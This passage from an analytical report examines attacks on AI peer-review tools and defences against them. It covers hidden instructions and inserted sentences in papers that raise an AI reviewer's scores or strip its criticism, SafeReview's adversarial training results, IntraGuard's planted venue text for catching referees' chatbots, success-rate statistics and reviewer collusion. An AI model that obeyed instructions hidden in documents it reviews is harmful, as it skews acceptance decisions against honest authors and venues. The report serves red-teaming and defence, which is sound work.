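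They ran three rounds on 500 NeurIPS 2024 papers. Each round took about 14 GPU-hours for the attacker and two hours on eight GPUs for the defender. They then tested on ICLR 2024 papers, using three attackers built from different small models. The table compares the original reviewer, a version with one round of defensive training, and SafeReview. Rank correlation measures how well the tool's ordering of the papers matches the human scores, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

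| Attacker | Reviewer | Human-rejected papers it accepted | Human-accepted papers it rejected | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 30.1% | 45.9% | 0.365 |
| None | SafeReview | 29.5% | 36.7% | 0.391 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 48.3% | 25.9% | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-4B | One round | 40.5% | 37.5% | 0.343 |
| Qwen3-4B | SafeReview | 38.2% | 33.7% | 0.409 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 56.4% | 14.7% | 0.339 |
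| Qwen3-8B | One round | 46.6% | 28.2% | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeReview | 45.3% | 21.6% | 0.396 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 42.6% | 29.5% | 0.359 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | One round | 40.6% | 30.4% | 0.343 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SafeReview | 37.0% | 34.4% | 0.392 |

SafeReview reduced the effect of the attacks but didn't remove it. The strongest attacker, Qwen3-8B, raised the share of human-rejected papers that the reviewer accepted by 26 percentage points with the original reviewer and by 16 with SafeReview. For the other two attackers, the increase fell by between two fifths and a half.

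The evidence that repeated rounds help is weaker. Three rounds of training lowered the share of human-rejected papers accepted by only 1.3 to 3.6 points compared with one round, which could be chance in a test set with roughly 850 such papers. The rank correlation improved more clearly, by 0.04 to 0.07, but the researchers seem to have chosen the length of training using the same results they report, since the best value in that comparison is also 0.409. Some of the improvement may therefore be luck.

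In one example of a successful repair, the original reviewer gave a clean paper 4.0 and rejected it, partly because its only experiment was a toy problem. When the paper included the attack's inserted sentences, the same reviewer rated it 6.5, praised the writing it had previously criticised, and recommended acceptance. SafeReview rated the same attacked copy 4.75 and rejected it.

On clean papers, SafeReview did at least as well as the original, but the variance in its ratings between repeated runs rose from 0.24 to 0.30. An operator would have to measure the noise floor again after this kind of repair. The attack still changed the decision on 30.4% of papers just below the acceptance line, although this figure includes any changes that would have happened without it.

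In each round of SafeReview's training, the defender trains after the attacker, so the finished model has already trained on the last attacker's output. The published procedure doesn't include training a new attacker against the finished model. An operator should do this before relying on a model like SafeReview.

SafeReview also doesn't work for commercial models that operators can't retrain, but the attack does. When Xin and colleagues tried their attacker's insertions on Gemini 3 Flash, the share of human-rejected papers it accepted rose from 19.9% to 84.1%. A blunt request for praise had little effect on GPT-5.4 in an earlier study, but the insertions raised its share from 32.7% to 51.6%. Operators of such models can easily add a warning to the prompt. On DeepReviewer, a warning reduced the share from 48.3% to 43.6%, about half the reduction SafeReview achieved.

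### Changing the process around the tool

An operator can also limit how much a successful attack achieves. AAAI's tool gave no score or recommendation, so authors had no number to inflate, but they could still benefit if criticism disappeared. In seven of the eight models Zhao and colleagues tested, hidden instructions reduced the number of negative comments by 1.4 to 3.3 per review and added far fewer positive ones. Removing the score therefore leaves much of the problem in place, and testers of a tool without scores should check whether its reviews still mention planted errors.

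Separate stages can keep an attack from spreading if each receives only what it needs. A stage that checks a proof, for example, may not need the abstract or the authors' account of why the work matters. AAAI's stages lacked this protection because each one received all the earlier results. Separation also removes context, so a stage might flag an assumption that the authors justify elsewhere. Testers can measure both effects by attacking one section and checking whether the other stages' findings change, then repeating the comparison on honest papers. Withholding the prompts, as AAAI did, may slow an attacker but doesn't repair a weak stage.

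Xin and colleagues say that people should keep the final decision, but this protects a venue only if those people can disagree with the AI review. A referee who reads a favourable AI review first may look less hard for problems, so a venue could ask referees to submit their own reports before seeing the AI's. This would delay any help from the tool. No published experiment seems to have measured how much any of these process changes reduces the effect of an attack.

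### When the tool is a referee's private chatbot

If a venue removes hidden text from an author's PDF before sending it to referees, any instructions in that text won't reach the chatbots they use. The venue can't harden a chatbot that a referee uses privately, because it doesn't control the model, the prompt or the way the software reads the file.

IntraGuard, Ma and colleagues' system, tries to stop or expose the outsourcing itself. It adds the venue's own hidden text to the paper. This text can tell the chatbot to refuse, show a warning, or include certain phrases in the review. A refusal also defeats an author's instruction, because there is no review to manipulate. If the text asks for certain phrases instead, the chatbot still writes the review, and the organisers have to find it before it influences a decision.

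The 76% and 84% success rates given earlier are averages for the best of three ways of placing the text, and results varied widely between chatbots. For refusals and warnings, the rate ranged from 40% on ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 to 100% on one version of Qwen Chat. For markers, it ranged from 42% to 100%. The method takes about one second per paper on an ordinary computer, and the pages looked the same in six common PDF readers and browsers. It slightly interfered with copying text, which could annoy honest referees.

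Marker phrases that are too common can lead to false accusations. One pair of ordinary expressions appeared together in 0.05% of 90,034 ICLR 2026 reviews, or about 45 reviews unrelated to IntraGuard. Longer phrases lowered the rate to 0.00%. Referees can also remove the markers without knowing what they are. With one chatbot, the markers appeared in 29 of 36 reviews, but in only 5 of 36 when the referee had the chatbot reword its review.

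IntraGuard works only while chatbots obey instructions in uploaded documents. Ma and colleagues attribute its drop in effectiveness between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to the newer model's safety training, because GPT-5.2 often treated the venue's text as malicious and refused to follow it. As developers make chatbots more resistant to hidden instructions, authors will find them harder to manipulate, but venues will also find it harder to catch referees who use them.

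## What testing cannot show when authors adapt

A red team tests a tool before authors submit their papers, using the attacks it can think of. Some authors will later try other attacks. Part of the remaining risk is statistical, and part depends on what authors learn, share and stand to gain.

### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose a red team attacks a repaired tool 300 times and never succeeds. The true success rate p may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. In general, after n failures and no successes,

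95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures, which would cost up to $3,000 at AAAI's cost per review. A large conference could afford that.

The bound also covers only attacks and papers like those in the test, and a bigger budget doesn't change that. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. From that result alone, a tester would put the success rate at no more than 1.5%. But when the same model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts failed. The formula gives a bound of 0.05%, but Willison warns that those failures don't guarantee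 that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

Even a rate of 1% leaves room for many successes, because attackers can try again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts:

P(success within K) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An author who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A report that gives only the success rate for a single attempt therefore understates what a persistent author can do.

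### When attempts are not independent

An average success rate of 1% could mean that an attack has a 1% chance of working on any given paper, or that it always works on one paper in 100 and never on the other 99. In the second case, an author who repeats the attack 50 times still has only a 1% chance of success, because every attempt on a resistant paper fails.

Gray Swan's tests of AI agents fall between these extremes. The table compares the measured rates with the formula's predictions. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

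| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The formula can also give too low a figure, because an author who learns from each failure has a better chance the next time. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge in which teams attacked a system protected by different detectors. Teams that beat a detector had first made an average of 89 to 506 failed submissions, depending on the detector. A few very long searches raise these averages, and teams that never succeeded are not counted. Even so, a red team that stopped after 300 failures could easily have stopped too soon.

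A venue can limit how many attempts authors get at its own tool, as AAAI did by reviewing each paper only once. A journal that runs its tool again on every revision gives the author another attempt, along with feedback on the last one.

Tools for authors can undo these limits. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, favours letting authors run a technical check before they submit. It also advises journals that run such a check to keep control of the prompt and the model. If authors had the journal's exact version, they could test drafts against it as often as they liked.

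No venue can stop authors from testing attacks on a stand-in reviewer or from submitting a rejected paper elsewhere. If every venue used the same model, an attack that failed at one would probably fail at the next, but a successful attack would work at all of them. Using different models would prevent that, but it would also give a persistent author a new chance with each submission.

### Many authors against one red team

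A red team has a few members and a deadline. ICML's 2026 submissions had 76,159 authors, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). If one of them finds an attack and posts it, the rest can use it.

The nearly identical wording of the hidden instructions found in 2025 suggests that they spread this way. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the computer scientist Nil Mamano interviews an author who got the idea from a post on X. The author believed a referee's chatbot had caused an earlier rejection, and added the instruction without consulting the co-authors.

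Researchers also seem willing to work together to influence who reviews their papers. Referees at large conferences bid for the papers they want to review, and two authors can agree to bid for each other's. In August 2026, AAAI told its community it had evidence that people "may be attempting" to coordinate such exchanges for the 2027 conference. It promised to block all assignments resulting from mutual bids in its main matching rounds, and to audit the reviews in any reciprocal pairs that remained.

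AAAI had already tried to prevent this twice. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022) notes that AAAI's 2021 conference blocked reciprocal assignments and required reviewers from different regions. The 2025 conference's matching method had no such constraint, according to *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They calculate that the 2025 method would have produced 950 reciprocal pairs from mutual bids in the first phase of the 2026 conference. Their replacement produced none and kept 97.2% of the achievable match quality. Many of the 950 may have been innocent, since specialists in a narrow field often want to read each other's work. If the reports about the 2027 conference are right, the new method did not stop people from trying.

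Colluders can switch to another route when one is closed. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* shows that they could get assigned each other's papers without bidding, by exploiting the software that matches a submission's text to reviewers' earlier publications. Colluders are also hard to catch. When *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* appeared, no research had yet shown that anyone could identify such groups.

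All this concerns human referees, and nobody has documented a group coordinating attacks on an AI review tool. But such a group would have an advantage over a lone author. Every author in AAAI's pilot received an AI review, so 20 cooperating authors could have compared 20 examples of the tool's output and adjusted a stand-in for the tool to match them.

Authors can also choose the conditions of the attack. At ICML, they could insist on referees who had agreed not to use language models, or accept either policy. In Kim and colleagues' later survey, 22.5% of referees under the ban said they had used a model, compared with 91.5% of those allowed limited use. An author with a hidden instruction would therefore do better to accept either policy. Authors accepted either policy for 70.6% of main-track papers, presumably for honest reasons in nearly every case.

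### A new model is a different target

Test results for one model are a poor guide to how well its replacement will resist attacks. In the tests that Schneier on Security cites, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, but 30.4% and 43.9% against Terra and Luna, two less capable versions of GPT-5.6. An operator that switched from Sol to Luna would have more than doubled the attackers' success rate.

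Upgrading the model can also help. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate for Anthropic's models fell from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. It also reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios, which by the formula above is consistent with a rate of up to 2.3%. But rewording a paper could still influence a model that ignored every injected instruction.

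Changing the model also hurts attackers, because an attack rehearsed on the old model may not work on the new one. An operator could therefore test several models in advance and choose one at random after the submission deadline. It would have to run a full red-team test and measure a separate noise floor for each candidate.

### Publishing the findings or keeping them secret

Publishing a weakness helps other operators repair their tools, but it also helps authors attack unrepaired ones. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the prompts and model versions they use, and how they use the tool, so that outsiders can audit it. AAAI withheld the wording of its prompts.

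How much secrecy protects a tool depends on the attack. Hidden instructions work better when they target particular fields of a review form, but an author has to know what the form contains to write them. Secrecy does less against rewording, because the abstract rewriting that Gal reports doesn't require the author to know which model will review the paper.

Hidden instructions are also hard to keep secret once thousands of people have the files. Referees found the ones that NeurIPS had declined to discuss, and The Scientist printed two of the telltale phrases. ICML had published its method, and the essay *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* predicts that next year referees will check a PDF for such marks before giving it to a chatbot. A prompt on the operator's server is easier to protect, although authors can infer parts of it from the reviews.

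Keeping everything secret also has a drawback, because authors then have to trust a tool that only its operator has examined. An operator can publish success rates for each class of attack and share the attacks only with the model's developer and other venues. Outside evaluators could examine the tool's prompts in confidence, and the operator could publish the prompts once it stops using them. Authors would still learn which classes of attack work, but they can already learn that from the academic literature.

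### When authors write for the score

An AI reviewer's score can become less informative even if nobody breaks a rule. Hatzel and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites evidence that companies already behave this way, revising their financial disclosures once they know that machines read them.

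A simple model shows how this affects a conference. Suppose a paper's score is the sum of its quality, random error and whatever the author gains by writing for the AI. If the three are unrelated and have standard deviations σ_q, σ_e and σ_g, then

correlation between score and quality = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e² + σ_g²)

Let σ_q and σ_e both be 1 point. If nobody optimises, the correlation is 0.71. If a random half of the authors each gain 2 points, σ_g is also 1 and the correlation falls to 0.58. If every author gains 2 points, σ_g is zero and the ranking stays as informative as before, although a fixed acceptance threshold now lets too many papers through. The damage to the ranking is therefore greatest when only some authors optimise, especially if those with weak papers are the keenest to do it.

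*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists three mechanisms from earlier work on Goodhart's law: selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. In peer review, selection means that when a venue picks the highest-scoring papers, it also picks some whose scores are too high by luck. Intervention means changing something that used to accompany good research, such as polished English, without changing the research. Red-teaming imitates adversarial authors, but selection and honest polishing would make the score less reliable even if nobody attacked the tool.

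The experiments suggest that authors would have little need to cheat. When Hatzel and colleagues let the editing model invent results, scores rose for no more papers than after cosmetic edits and fell for more (28% versus 22%). But the model seldom invented evidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much deliberate fraud would raise scores. The same model also served as both editor and reviewer.

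AI reviewers may also favour AI-written papers. In *LLM-REVal*'s simulations, these beat human-written papers on the same topic in 66% of pairings and lost in 26%. At a venue that allows AI writing, an author could openly take advantage of this preference, and a red team would record no attack. The venue could still detect drift in the tool's scores by having experts score a sample of submissions every year and comparing their scores with the tool's.

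### How far sanctions and human judgement help

Sanctions can make detectable attacks a bad bet. Let b be a paper's chance of acceptance without an attack, a its chance with an undetected attack, and d the chance of detection. If detection means rejection plus a further penalty worth L accepted papers, the attack pays only when

d < (a − b) / (a + L)

Suppose the attack raises the chance of acceptance from 25% to 40%. If the author risks only the rejection of that paper, the attack is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 37.5%. If the author would also lose two accepted papers to a ban, a detection rate of about 6% is enough to deter the attack. AAAI threatens multi-year bans for authors who arrange reciprocal reviews, and ICML rejected hundreds of papers over its ban on AI reviewing.

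Blog of the APA's interview with an author suggests that such penalties can work. A conference rejected the author's paper after finding the instruction, and the author now says a harmless instruction would have been better because it might not have risked rejection. But the author hadn't realised that the instruction could count as misconduct, and a penalty deters only people who know about it.

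Sanctions do nothing about rewording and may push authors towards it. In Kim and colleagues' survey, more than a fifth of respondents under ICML's ban said they had broken it, which suggests that people ignore rules when detection seems unlikely.

Defenders of AI review tools can fairly reply that authors manipulate human referees too, as the bidding schemes show. Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors partly cancel out when several referees read a paper, whereas models tend to make the same mistakes. This difference is real, but human review also has central points of failure, since a group that manipulates the matching software can choose friendly referees for all its papers.

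An AI review without a score may also have little influence, because only 13.8% of committee respondents in AAAI's survey said it had changed their view of the paper. But only 12 of the committee's 1,434 questionnaires about AI reviews came from area chairs, who help decide which papers are accepted. People may also fail to notice what influenced them. In addition, several people read each paper. If three readers each had an independent 13.8% chance of changing their view, at least one would do so for 36% of papers.

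The survey doesn't show which way people changed their minds, or what would have happened if an attack had removed the criticism from the review. ICML's experiment doesn't show the effect of attacks either. Kim and colleagues found that allowing referees limited use of AI barely changed the acceptance rate, which was 27.0% under one policy and 26.5% under the other. An average over thousands of mostly honest papers would hardly change if a few dozen authors had manipulated their reviews.

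### The dispute over deployment

Baumann and colleagues oppose letting today's AI systems write reviews. They say any automated reviewer must preserve the variety of expert opinion and must not be easy for authors to game. They take their laundering experiment as evidence that current systems are too easy to game.

They found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. Hatzel and colleagues cite a similar correlation between human referees, about 0.14, from the same work, so the low figure is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it seems. Agreement among models could reflect shared bias or just less random error. Either way, a second AI review adds less new information than a second human one.

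They also compared human and AI reviews on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher AI score 71% of the time. This comparison favours human reviews, since the people who made the decisions may have given them more weight.

Biswas and colleagues favour using AI reviews alongside human ones, with people making the decisions. In AAAI's survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria, most strongly for spotting technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues. Some saw an impartial AI review as a safeguard against certain kinds of malicious behaviour by human referees. These opinions don't show that the reviews led to better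 decisions or that the tool resisted manipulation.

The two camps agree on much. AAAI replaced no human referee, and Baumann and colleagues accept AI for tasks that people can quickly verify, such as finding invented references. They disagree about whether a venue may use AI judgements of a paper's merits before independent tests have shown that the tool is sound. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 referees did not support official AI reviews. But venues have many papers to review. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, warns that machine evaluations could harm science, but notes that much reviewing falls to unpaid and overburdened early-career researchers.

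The strongest argument for an official tool is that refusing one doesn't keep AI out of peer review. Referees use private chatbots even when they have promised not to, and venues can't fix those chatbots' weaknesses. An official tool can have a fixed prompt, a log and a red team. But it gives attackers a single target that reads every submission, whereas a private chatbot affects only the papers its user reviews. An official tool reduces the overall risk only if it is much harder to manipulate than the chatbots, or if referees stop using chatbots once they have it. No published study has measured either condition.

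Some venues are proceeding cautiously. Besides the NeurIPS experiment with AI-assisted referees, EMNLP, a conference on language technology, is running an experiment that shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have answered the human referees. The AI reviews play no part in the decision, so authors have nothing to gain by attacking the tool. The experiment therefore also can't show how authors would behave if the reviews counted.
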